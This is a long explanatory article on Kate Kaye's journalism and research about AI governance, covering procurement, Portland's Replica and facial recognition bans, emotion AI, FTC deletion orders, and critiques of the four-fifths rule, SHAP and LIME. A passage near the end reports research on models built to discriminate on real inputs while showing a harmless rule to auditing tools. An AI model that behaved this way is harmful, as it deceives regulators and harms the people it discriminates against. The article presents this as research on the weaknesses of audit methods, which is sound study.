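# Kate Kaye's reporting and research on AI governance

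## Kate Kaye's career and reporting on government algorithms

Kate Kaye is a technology journalist and researcher in Portland, Oregon, who has covered the uses of personal data since about 1999. Her early work dealt with online advertising and political campaigns. Since 2019 much of her work has been about artificial intelligence. She first reported on the AI systems that cities and companies were buying and selling. In February 2023 she became deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit research group, where she has continued to work on AI.

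Kaye began her career in the digital marketing trade press. In 2009 she published *Campaign '08: A Turning Point for Digital Media*, a book on how the 2008 presidential campaigns used the internet and voter data. According to Talking Biz News, she worked for nearly seven years at ClickZ News, where she was managing editor, and moved to Advertising Age in November 2012 to cover the data industry. She then left for SalientMG, a communications firm, to write for technology clients who wanted to raise their executives' profiles and to host a podcast with such executives. Her World Privacy Forum biography omits this job, in which she worked in the industry she had covered as a reporter.

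By 2019 Kaye was freelancing on technology ethics and publishing some of the work on her own website, RedTail (RedTailMedia.org). The OECD lists it as a "tech and AI ethics reporting website", and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) also calls it her site. Digiday, a publication on media and marketing, later hired her to cover platforms, data and privacy. In October 2021 she left for the technology news outlet Protocol as a senior reporter on AI and data (Ahmed, 2021, *Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter*). There she wrote about corporate AI ethics and emotion AI, which is software that infers a person's emotional or mental state from the face, voice or behaviour.

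Kaye's current title is a little uncertain. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press lists her as deputy director of the Forum and host of its podcast, *Privacy on the Ground*. In August 2026, however, Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) introduced her as an independent journalist in an interview that Sadiq (2026) published as *Portland independent journalist's new podcast explores trust in the age of AI*. She mentioned "separate research work that I do" but did not name an employer. Nobody in the broadcast suggested she had left the Forum, and both descriptions may well be true.

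The interview was prompted by *Trust Control*, a seven-part podcast about attempts to turn trust into a score, which Kaye made on an Oregon State University fellowship. One episode follows a photographer who digitised her tintypes (photographs made on metal plates) and attached a cryptographically signed record of their origin and edits. After the images had passed through various online platforms, the checking system marked them invalid, though the pictures themselves had not changed. Kaye told OPB that the idea of trust scores "kind of disturbed me" when she first encountered it, but that she was not calling such scoring good or bad. In much of her journalism, she similarly looks into things that make her uneasy and leaves most of the judgments to other people.

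The World Privacy Forum, which Pam Dixon founded in 2003 and still leads, does research and consumer education on privacy and on how institutions govern data. Its *About Us* page describes earlier work on data brokers, medical identity theft (a term the group coined) and the scoring of consumers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, corporations and *cy pres* awards, which are sums from privacy lawsuits that courts direct to related charities. The group says it has policies to protect its independence. It also has some ties to the institutions it studies. Dixon sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's AI principles, and Kaye belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability.

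Kaye's work from this point on often uses two terms, *responsible AI* and *AI governance tool*. Responsible AI means the policies and practices by which organisations try to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Examples include a bank checking whether its lending model turns down one group far more often than another, and a company setting up a board to review new products. The Forum uses "AI governance tool" to mean a questionnaire, process, guide, metric or piece of software that people use to map, measure or manage the risks of an AI system. The term excludes laws, but it covers the form an agency fills in when a statute orders it to assess its software.

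### Buying rules and machine learning

In February 2019 the IAPP published Kaye's article "Why old-school government procurement needs a rewrite for new AI tech". She argued that governments were making public policy through purchases, under rules not designed for that purpose.

Procurement rules are meant to prevent graft and favouritism, hold down costs and give bidders a fair chance. An agency generally describes what it wants, compares offers, and checks that the delivery matches the description. This process works less well for machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past data, than it does for office furniture. In pretrial risk assessment, one of the uses Kaye mentions, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Somebody has to choose which of those outcomes to predict, which records the program learns from, and how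 high a score must be before it counts against the defendant. These choices affect who waits for trial in jail. Neither a low price nor fair bidding reveals them, and an agency that buys the program ready-made may be accepting the vendor's choices without any official having argued for them in public.

Kaye took this point from Deirdre Mulligan, then co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. Mulligan had told a conference in Atlanta the month before that agencies were acquiring such systems as though they were off-the-shelf products. Her research partner, the law professor Kenneth Bamberger, told Kaye that with machine learning, "the policy is happening all the time." A check at delivery is therefore not enough, and Bamberger wanted agencies to keep testing the outputs for as long as a system runs. Mulligan and Bamberger set out the full legal case later that year in *Procurement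 as Policy* (2019).

The article included remedies from several sources. The research group AI Now had proposed that agencies assess a system's likely effects on a community, let outside researchers track it over time, take public comments, and give the people affected a way to contest decisions. Katya Abazajian of the Sunlight Foundation, which worked with cities on open government, wanted contracts to specify who owns the data, how it may be used and how long it may be kept. She also said that many of the cities she dealt with still ran procurement on paper, which made it hard for residents to follow a deal online.

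Kaye's strongest evidence was a 2017 law review article by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who found that governments often held few records about their own algorithms, either because no one had written them or because contractors had kept them. The rest was mostly expert opinion. Kaye quoted academics, campaigners and the chief executive of one vendor, but nobody who buys software for a government. Her opening example was a data-heavy neighbourhood in Toronto that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was still planning. Critics said that residents had too little say, and the company answered that it had met more than 18,000 of them. It dropped the project in 2020, citing economic uncertainty, so the case never showed whether better consultation would have saved the project or ended it sooner.

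Later research supports the general claim. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. The researchers concluded that procurement habits rooted in decades-old laws and norms determine which AI a city buys and who holds power over it afterwards. This was the first empirical study of the question, which suggests that Kaye's sources were relying heavily on informed guesswork five years earlier. The sample is small, but it consists of the kind of buyers missing from her article.

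The 2019 article did not cover donated software, which new purchasing rules do little to control. In *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) describe how the New Orleans police came to use predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated the software, so the deal bypassed the city's usual procurement process, and the public learned of it only in 2018. The US federal government has since revised its own rules. The IAPP reported that memos of April 2025 gave agencies 180 days to comply with new terms for acquiring AI.

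### Portland and the Replica project

The 2019 article lists Portland among the few cities that had begun to prepare. The city had adopted a framework in June 2018 in which it promised to protect privacy and address equity before any "smart city" project went ahead. Kaye then spent about two years following one such project in Portland, her own city.

The product was Replica, which Sidewalk Labs developed and spun off as a separate company in September 2019. The Intercept (2019) described it as a way for planners to model a whole city's patterns of movement. Replica started with location records from a sample of mobile phones. In the Portland plan, the sample was about 5% of the population's devices, according to Govlaunch's *Portland, OR ended its digital twin pilot with Replica*. Replica used these records to build a statistical model of travel, then used the model to generate *synthetic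 data*: an artificial population whose members have demographic traits and make trips for stated reasons. Planners would see only the artificial people, not the phone records. That protects privacy to a degree, but it also means planners need independent counts of real traffic to check whether the model is right.

Portland's council approved the project in December 2018, a 12-month effort with a $457,300 budget, shared with the regional government, Metro, and the transit agency, TriMet. The project's appeal was its data on pedestrians and cyclists. Cities have precise figures for cars and buses but poor ones for people walking or cycling, which weakens the case for funding paths and crossings. Metro also hoped to predict how transport decisions would affect vulnerable residents.

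Early on, OPB found that neither Metro nor the city's transportation bureau fully understood where Sidewalk Labs got its location data. Documents before the council named Android phones and Google apps, but officials said there might be other sources. In May 2019, Kaye reported in the technology outlet GeekWire that residents' awareness of the project was questionable. Silicon Florist (2019), a Portland technology blog, reproduced the passage. When Kaye asked about outreach, the transportation bureau cited one council hearing and one public forum.

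Kaye broke the news of the project's end on RedTail in February 2021, and the BBC covered it within days. The emails she obtained through freedom of information requests make this the best documented of her local stories. BikePortland's *Metro terminates 'smart city' data project meant to help count bikes* (2021) quotes the central exchange. By August 2020 Metro had decided that Replica failed its acceptance criteria, the tests a product must pass before the customer accepts it. Replica proposed changing the criteria. Eliot Rose, Metro's technology strategist, replied that on those terms Metro could not use the product for the purposes it had wanted it for, which were bicycle and pedestrian data, its travel model and detailed equity analysis. The company's representative blamed the data Metro had supplied for checking the model, which came from seven bicycle sensors and from pedestrian counts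 that covered two hours a day at each location.

Business Insider's *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs has abandoned another US smart city project* (2021) reports that a Replica spokesperson told the BBC the company had refused to compromise on privacy and that this had frustrated Metro. Metro said that it ended the relationship after reviewing the draft data, and that it had paid nothing. The two accounts are partly compatible. Metro did ask for less processed data, which Replica regarded as a threat to privacy, and a customer who doubts a model has an obvious reason to want to see the data behind it. But the emails show that the quality of the bicycle and pedestrian estimates was in dispute months before the relationship ended, which the company left out of its public statement. Replica's complaint about the seven sensors also has some merit, because with so little real traffic to compare against,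 neither side could have shown convincingly how accurate the model was.

The episode complicates the 2019 argument. The agencies had given Replica a sole-source contract, without competing bids, and approved the work before they knew exactly where the data came from, much as Kaye's sources would have predicted. Yet an acceptance test, a long-established procurement tool, stopped the project. Metro had set the product's requirements in advance and declined to relax them. Kaye noted at the start of her story that few agencies examine software this closely before they deploy it.

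### The ban on facial recognition

Portland took a blunter approach to facial recognition when its city council unanimously passed two bans on September 9, 2020. The first took effect immediately and barred city bureaus from acquiring or using the technology. The second took effect on January 1, 2021, and barred private entities from using it in places of public accommodation such as shops, restaurants and hotels. According to the law firm Hunton, no other US jurisdiction had restricted private use in this way before. Kaye covered the vote for the online magazine OneZero and followed the legislation in *Banned in PDX*, a podcast series for the Portland radio station XRAY.

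The ban on private use had a local target, the convenience store chain Jacksons. At least three of its shops used facial recognition software to scan customers' faces before the front door opened, according to a report in The Oregonian quoted in Silicon Florist's *Roundup* (2020). In *Banned in PDX*, Kaye reported that former police officers had helped create the software. She also found that Amazon had spent $24,000 lobbying Portland's lawmakers against the ban, and that a Washington think tank with close ties to technology firms had been pressing for police use of such systems in Portland and elsewhere. After the vote, she reported that a store chain was considering closing its doors overnight because of the ban.

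The council's reasons were bias and privacy. The ordinances state that facial recognition has a *disparate impact* on people of color and people with disabilities, meaning that a system neutral on its face produces markedly worse outcomes for them. In its report of the vote, OPB (2020) cited an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women. That number comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that identifies individuals, so it is weaker evidence about the cameras at Jacksons than it sounds. The privacy argument would stand even if the software made no mistakes. Business groups wanted narrower rules. The Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception for banks and a moratorium instead of a ban, while the Portland Business Alliance wanted the council to single out inappropriate uses. The council granted neither request and also dropped a proposed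 exemption for airlines at the city's airport.

Kaye found in the series that the sheriff's office in neighbouring Washington County had been using Amazon's facial recognition at almost no cost. Procurement rules that depend on contract size are likely to miss a system that cheap, as New Orleans missed its donated one. Portland's first ordinance applies regardless of price because it forbids use as well as acquisition. But it binds only the city's own bureaus, so the Washington County sheriff could keep using the system.

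## Protocol reporting on emotion AI and corporate AI ethics

In the spring of 2022, Kaye wrote for Protocol about companies that wanted software to infer people's emotions, a different use from the facial identification covered by Portland's ban.

### Intel's classroom system

On April 17, 2022, Kaye reported that Intel and Classroom Technologies, which makes the virtual school software Class that runs on top of Zoom, planned to test a system that Intel says detects whether students are bored, distracted or confused. Classroom Technologies had announced the partnership in a blog post on March 23, according to Inverse's *Intel’s classroom AI scans student faces for boredom and frustration*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reports about AI harms, reprints Kaye's article, Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022).

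Intel's researchers began by recording students in classrooms on laptops with 3D cameras. They hired psychologists to label the emotions in the videos, and used the data only when at least two of three psychologists agreed on the label. The labelled videos became the "ground truth", the set of correct answers used to train a machine learning model to match visual patterns to labels. During an online lesson, the system would combine images from a student's camera with information about what the student was working on to estimate the student's state of understanding. If part of a lesson confused students, the teacher could then rethink how to teach it, as Gizmodo's *Emotion-Tracking Software Could Ding Your Kid for Looking Bored in Math* explained.

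The "correct answers", though, are what psychologists saw, which may differ from what students felt. Requiring two of the three psychologists to agree is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. They were surely not guessing, but if there were three labels and each psychologist had picked one at random, at least two would still have agreed in 21 of the 27 possible combinations, or 78% of the time. Nese Alyuz Civitci, a machine-learning researcher at Intel, told Kaye that the differences between states were tiny and "really hard for me to identify". Leaving out the disputed cases also removes the hardest ones, which will be common in a live lesson.

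Kaye also asked how Intel had tested its models. The researchers had not assessed whether the models matched students' actual emotions. Sinem Aslan, a research scientist who helped develop the system, said they looked at "how instrumental or how much a teacher can trust the models". In a document Intel gave Kaye, a teacher from the company's classroom study described catching emotional difficulties that would otherwise have come as a surprise. That is some evidence that the software was useful, but not that it was accurate, because checking on a quiet student may help even if the software misread the student's face.

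The system was far from being a product. Michael Chasen, the chief executive of Classroom Technologies, said it was not yet clear how Intel's technology would fit into Class, and he expected to evaluate it with one of the colleges that already used the software. His company was not paying Intel for the test. Aslan called the partnership a research proof of concept, and four days after publication Intel added that it had "no near-term plans to productize the technology". Some accounts made the system sound more advanced. Gizmodo wrote that Intel hoped to develop it for widespread distribution, and the Digital Futures Commission's *Automated empathy in education* says that the two companies created Class itself together and that it is claimed to detect boredom and confusion.

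One of several complaints from critics in Kaye's reporting was that the system could not do what Intel claimed. Kaye cited research finding that people express feelings through many subtle signals, which makes a single label a poor fit, and that expressions vary between cultures, situations and individuals. Todd Richmond, a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, added that a distracted student may have good personal reasons for it. In that case, even a correct reading could mislead a teacher about how to respond.

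Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, objected to the cameras. Some students do not want others to see where they live, and video uses battery power and mobile data that they may be paying for. Dancey also feared that administrators would use the readings against teachers up for promotion. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wondered whether students could contest a wrong result.

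Aslan replied that the purpose was to coach teachers and bring something like one-on-one tutoring to more students. "We don't want this technology to be a surveillance system," she said. Sampath responded that a school could use it that way whatever Intel intended, which seems right, because nothing Aslan described would have prevented it. Chasen said the technology was not yet mature, and that schools should weigh its output with other information and not, for example, hold inattention against a student with straight As. This is sensible advice, but it gives the output the most influence over students about whom the school has little other information.

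The article was fair to Intel in the space it gave the company's researchers. Its coverage of the science was less thorough, as Kaye summarised the research without quoting anyone who studies emotion. Touretzky (2022), in *interesting article on computer vision for classroom surveillance*, forwarded the article to a mailing list under a harsher headline, in which "others" call the tool "morally reprehensible". In the article, only Dancey uses that phrase, to predict what most teachers would think.

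### From a face to a feeling

The main scientific review of the subject is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined whether people who feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but also express anger in many other ways and scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. Barrett told Raconteur, a British business publication, that the findings "call into question the scientific justification used by some emotion AI technologies".

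Specificity matters most for software, because software has to infer the feeling from the face. In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 20 are bored. If 60% of the bored students and 30% of the others look blank, then 12 bored students and 24 others look blank. A system that flagged every blank face as bored would be wrong about two-thirds of the students it flagged, even though bored students are twice as likely to look blank.

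The review alone is not conclusive evidence against Intel's system. The six emotions it covered did not include boredom or confusion, and Intel's system used information about the student's task as well as the face. That was an improvement, since Barrett and colleagues stressed how much an expression's meaning depends on context. But measuring how much it helped would require testing the system against an independent measure of students' states, and Intel's researchers told Kaye they had been studying a different question.

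Later studies have found evidence on both sides. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that measured both emotion and expression, and found that the predicted facial expressions did not reliably accompany the classic emotions. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published the same year by Alan Cowen and colleagues, used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions occurred in the same kinds of situation, such as weddings or sporting events, across most of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random or purely local, but it links them to occasions rather than emotions, and a wedding guest may be smiling out of politeness. Neither study would justify telling a teacher that a particular student is bored.

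### Sales calls and the campaign against Zoom

A few days before the Intel story, Kaye described Q for Sales, an emotion AI product from the software company Uniphore, in *Companies are using AI to monitor your mood during sales calls*. During a video call, it analyses the customer's words, tone of voice, eye and facial movements, and body language to estimate emotions such as happiness, surprise, disgust and fear. It displays two moving gauges beside the customer's image, for sentiment and engagement. A salesperson might see them rise at the mention of a feature and fall at the price. Uniphore also tracks everyone on a buying committee from meeting to meeting and reports the "emotional state of a deal".

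Uniphore told Kaye that the software works only when everyone on the call has approved recording, and that it does not build profiles of individuals. Investors had recently put $400 million into the company at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

The most damaging comments about these products came from their makers. Patrick Ehlen, Uniphore's vice-president of AI, told Raconteur that no AI system can read a person's internal emotional state with high accuracy, and that the technology was too unreliable for very big decisions. Gorish Aggarwal, head of the rival firm Sybill, preferred to call its product "behaviour AI" because nobody can tell from a face alone whether a person is fearful or angry. Aggarwal said Sybill could detect nodding with up to 95% precision. That claim is much safer because anyone can check a video for a nod, but the salesperson still has to decide what the nod meant. Both firms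 were still studying whether their software improved sales. Sybill was also looser about consent, telling people on the call that it was recording and taking notes but not mentioning AI.

Kaye also reported that Zoom planned similar features. Zoom IQ for Sales, the version released that week, analysed sentiment only after a meeting had ended, according to Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* (2022). Zoom was researching emotion recognition for later products, and it responded to Protocol by citing studies suggesting the field had made some progress.

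The reporting led Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, to start a campaign to stop Zoom, and the group's open letter, *Dear Zoom*, cites Protocol's story as the source of the news. In the letter, the group called the feature manipulative, discriminatory and pseudoscientific, and predicted that Zoom would end up selling it to schools and employers who would use it for discipline. The charges of manipulation and pseudoscience are somewhat in tension, since software that cannot detect moods is not much help in exploiting them. The charge of discrimination holds even if the software works badly. If it assumes that everyone shows interest in the same way, it will misjudge people whose faces or voices work differently, and the worse it performs, the more of them it will misjudge.

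The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) co-signed a letter to Zoom's chief executive, and by May 11 news agencies were covering the dispute, as in TechCentral's *New Zoom AI tool spurs backlash from privacy rights groups* (2022). Zoom declined Raconteur's request for an interview. It kept the sales product and later renamed it Zoom Revenue Accelerator. In *Selling with Empathy*, Uniphore also still promotes emotion AI as a way to read buyers.

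The group's prediction about employers has come partly true, though not because of Zoom. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes tools that judge fast-food workers' tone through their headsets, and an app called MorphCast that analyses people's emotions in meetings. Figures from the consulting firm Gartner are a poor measure of how common emotion AI is, because they cover worker surveillance software in general, including location tracking and keystroke logging. Gartner found that the share of companies using such software rose from 30% to 60% during the pandemic, and The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites a Gartner figure of nearly two-thirds for large US companies.

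### The European ban

The European Union has since outlawed the use that Intel and Class had in mind. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Lawmakers cited limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, much as the 2019 review had, and added that employers and schools hold power over the people whose emotions they would infer. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, in June 2021, before Kaye's stories appeared.

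The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, and its definitions create further gaps. It defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban does not cover software that judges mood from the text of an email. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect drowsiness in drivers either. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, which would rule out Intel's system. They also bar a call centre from tracking its employees' emotions but allow it to track those of its customers.

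Sales software therefore seems to fall outside the ban as long as it analyzes the buyer's emotions and not the seller's. The law is less clear about corporate buyers, who are also at work during the call, but for another company. Outside schools and workplaces, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who deploy it to tell people that it is being used on them.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and remains in force in late 2026. It carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so an American college could still run the test Chasen described.

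### Ethics at a computer vision conference

Emotion AI depends on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and in the summer of 2022 Kaye wrote about that field's leading research conference, CVPR. According to Biometric Update's *Ethical AI and biometrics move forward. More industry, academia effort needed* (2022), she argued that researchers were only slowly beginning to take the ethical effects of their work seriously. Most of the tutorials, workshops and papers made little mention of ethics. This was also one of the places where Kaye gave her own opinion, writing that "dismissive attitudes toward ethical considerations" can hinder companies that want to put their published principles into practice.

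The organisers could point to CVPR's *Ethics Guidelines* (2022), adapted from those of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, as some progress. The guidelines "strongly encourage" authors to discuss the social consequences of their work but do not require them to include an impact assessment in the published paper, so readers outside the review process might never see one. Kaye was right that this is a weak rule. Her evidence for dismissive attitudes is less direct, because authors may leave ethics out of a paper on a narrow technical problem for lack of space or because nobody asked for it.

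### Orders to delete algorithms

Kaye had already covered a harsher approach to corporate conduct in *Kill Your Algorithm*, a podcast she made at Digiday about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The podcast features Pam Dixon, whose organisation Kaye later joined. At Protocol, Kaye returned to the subject in *The FTC’s new enforcement weapon spells death for algorithms* (2022).

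Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete both data that a company gathered improperly and any models it built with them. A company that deletes only the data still profits from the violation, because a trained model keeps what it learned. The FTC had used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and against the photo app Everalbum in 2021. The new case concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app Kurbo had allegedly collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW settled, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms. The order covered those that resulted "in part or in whole" from the children's data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Ben Winters of EPIC told Kaye that a law for adults similar to COPPA, the US law on children's online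 privacy, would let the FTC use the remedy far more widely.

Kaye made more cautious claims in a 2022 Marketplace interview, *What does it mean to "destroy" an algorithm?*, than in her headline. She said outsiders didn't really know how the FTC would check that a company had complied, beyond asking for reports. Companies copy data and build models into many processes, and switching a model off does not delete it. A company may also rebuild a similar model from data it obtained lawfully. Kaye reported the view that deletion deters companies better than fines, which they treat as a cost of doing business, but she attributed it to other people, and it was a guess based on three cases.

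Her sources also expected the FTC to use the remedy again, and in 2023 it did, against the doorbell camera company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. But Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the agency could drop deletion orders. At a conference in March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described them as among "the more extreme measures".

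### Fairness tools and a hiring rule

In June 2022 Kaye reported on software that companies use voluntarily to check their AI for bias. Some of these tools encode the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Kaye was concerned that turning the rule into code can remove the human judgment that goes with it, and so make matters worse. Monitaur's *Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems* (2022) and We Count's *Why AI Fairness Tools Might Actually Cause More Problems* both summarise her article.

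Legal and technical research supports Kaye. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a preprint that appeared four months before the article, argues that the field of responsible AI treated one part of discrimination law as the whole. Watkins and Chen (2024) later presented the work at a major conference on algorithmic fairness. They surveyed popular fairness toolkits and found that developers had built the rule into them, which spread the mistake to users who might know nothing about the law behind the rule.

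Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, responded enthusiastically to Kaye's article. It agreed that firms too often choose "simple" fixes over a harder, more holistic approach, which is the approach Monitaur sells.

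## The Risky Analysis report on AI governance tools

Kaye returned to the four-fifths rule after she joined the World Privacy Forum. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined the guides, questionnaires and software that governments and international bodies publish to help people make AI fair and explainable. (A system is explainable if people can find out how it reached a particular output.) More than a third of the tools they studied in detail referred to at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised, one of which was the four-fifths rule.

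### Method and main finding

The research ran from late April to October 31, 2023. Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 tools and related projects and judged that 18 of them fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They also read research from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness and explainability, and interviewed specialists such as Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Tim Miller, a professor of AI at the University of Queensland. From this work they chose three measures to look for in the 18 tools: the four-fifths rule and two methods of explaining a model's output, SHAP and LIME.

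Seven of the 18 tools, or 38.9%, mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of these measures:

| Tool | Publisher | Measure or software | How it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bidding terms for AI projects | ChileCompra, Chile's procurement agency | LIME | The terms name it as an option |
| fAIr LAC in a box | Inter-American Development Bank | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | A handbook covers them, with a workbook section |
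| Responsible AI approach document, part 1 | NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy body | SHAP, LIME | Brief mention |
| Veritas | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Guidance documents discuss them |
| AI Verify | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP plug-in; the 2022 pilot version included AI Fairness 360 |
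| AI accountability framework | US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | AI Fairness 360 | The framework cites it as an example of guidance |
| Catalogue of tools and metrics | OECD | 15 entries | The catalogue describes and links to them |

The University of Chicago's Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are software packages that check models for bias. Kaye and Dixon included them because both draw on research that uses the four-fifths rule, although only Veritas names the rule itself.

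Kaye and Dixon called such uses "off-label", a term from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. The term fits the use of a US hiring rule in Singaporean banking guidance. It fits SHAP and LIME less well, because the governance tools suggest using them for their intended purpose, explaining the predictions of machine learning models. The complaint against them is that they do this unreliably. Kaye and Dixon's full wording, "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context", covers both complaints, but they count both in a single figure.

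### The four-fifths rule as software

Under the four-fifths rule, a company that hires 90% of the men who apply and 75% of the women passes, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.83. It passes even if it has thousands of applicants, in which case a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance. A company that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails because its ratio is 0.6, although picking eight of those 20 people at random would produce a gap at least as large about 65% of the time.

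The 1978 guidelines address some of this by allowing that a smaller difference may amount to adverse impact and that a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, described the rule as "a check" that investigators use at the start of an investigation. A program that only compares a ratio with 0.8 leaves out the rest of that investigation.

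It also doesn't specify which groups to compare, as Kaye had pointed out in her 2022 article. Michael Kearns and colleagues named the problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Suppose that equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, and a model accepts all the Black men and white women and nobody else. Each race and each sex has a 50% acceptance rate, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0 for both race and sex, even though the model rejected every Black woman and every white man.

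The threshold has little justification outside hiring. A scan that detects 90% of tumours in men and 75% in women would pass it, but few doctors would call the scan fair.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing the winnings of a team game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features and the winnings are its output. Suppose a lending model gives an applicant 10 points for income alone, 20 for job history alone and 50 for both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, while job history adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Shapley's method averages over the two orders, so income gets 20 points and job history gets 30, which add up to the full 50.

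The sum is correct but easy to misread. Without income, the score would fall to 20, not to 30 as an applicant might expect on learning that income contributed 20 points. This is because the two features add more points together than they do separately, and SHAP has divided that bonus between them. SHAP would produce the same explanation for a model with no such bonus, in which income always adds 20 and job history always adds 30. Elizabeth Kumar, another specialist Kaye and Dixon interviewed, had worked with colleagues on a way to measure what Shapley values leave out.

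The result also depends on what the modeller counts as a feature. If the lender records job history twice, as a start date and as years employed, Shapley's method divides the points among three features. Income now gets 23.3 points and each version of job history gets 13.3. This makes income the most important feature on the list, although the applicant and the model's decisions are the same.

Many users do not know about such problems. In a 2020 study that Kaye and Dixon cite, many of the data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

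LIME starts from one case, such as a loan application. It generates random variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, and the applicant earns $41,000. If the variations have incomes of $38,000, $42,000 and $44,000, the model rejects one and approves two, and LIME reports that income matters. If the incomes are $41,000, $43,000 and $45,000, the model approves all three, and income seems irrelevant. LIME normally generates thousands of variations, so two runs rarely differ this much, but with dozens of features the order of importance can still change.

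Kaye and Dixon wrote, based on an interview with Miller, that LIME will give a different explanation if someone runs it again on the same case. That is too strong, because a user can get the same explanation every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which points the software draws. Fixing the seed doesn't make the explanation more accurate, since the user may have fixed an unlucky draw.

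A greater danger is that dishonest developers can deceive these tools. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when the input described a real person but switched to a harmless rule when the input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial inputs, so they could report the harmless rule. A regulator who asks a company for a SHAP chart is therefore relying on the company's honesty.

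Kaye and Dixon said less about attempts to fix these methods. In 2019 Muhammad Rehman Zafar and Naimul Khan published a version of LIME that uses similar cases from the real data instead of random ones. A 2022 paper by Romaric Gaudel and colleagues, which Kaye and Dixon cite as evidence that LIME can be inaccurate, also proposes a correction. SHAP has a variant that calculates Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending, so Kaye and Dixon's statement that both methods approximate a complex model with a linear one is not true of every version of SHAP. Exact calculation does not resolve the deeper objection, because Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed in 2024 that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature irrelevant to a prediction above one that matters.

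The criticism is strongest when someone uses a SHAP or LIME score to explain an automated rejection to the person rejected, or to assure a regulator that a model is fair. It is weaker when a developer uses the score to look for bugs, because seeing that a medical model relies heavily on the hospital's name is useful even if the exact score is wrong.

### How much the 38% figure shows

Kaye and Dixon left out corporate tools and most tools from state and local governments, so seven out of 18 is not an estimate of how common the three measures are in AI governance generally. Even if the 18 tools had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share between about 17% and 64%. Small decisions about what to include also affect the result. Kaye and Dixon placed a British government portfolio of AI assurance techniques outside the 18, although it has a case study that uses SHAP.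 Including it would have made the result eight out of 19, or 42%.

A larger problem is that Risky Analysis counts every kind of reference equally. Singapore's AI Verify has a SHAP plug-in that companies can run on their own models, and the Inter-American Development Bank teaches Shapley values in a workbook. The Indian document mentions SHAP and LIME briefly. One of the Veritas documents warns that explanation methods "may themselves introduce bias", which is close to Kaye and Dixon's own view. Counting only tools that clearly supply one of the measures as software or worked exercises might have reduced the total from seven of the 18 to two.

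The GAO's framework is the weakest case because it is two steps removed from the 80% rule. It cites AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance on ethical principles. That package contains several algorithms, and the one at issue, the Disparate Impact Remover, comes from a 2015 paper that defines disparate impact with a version of the rule. The algorithm adjusts the data to make different groups' values look more alike, and the user chooses how much to adjust it. It does not test anything against an 80% threshold.

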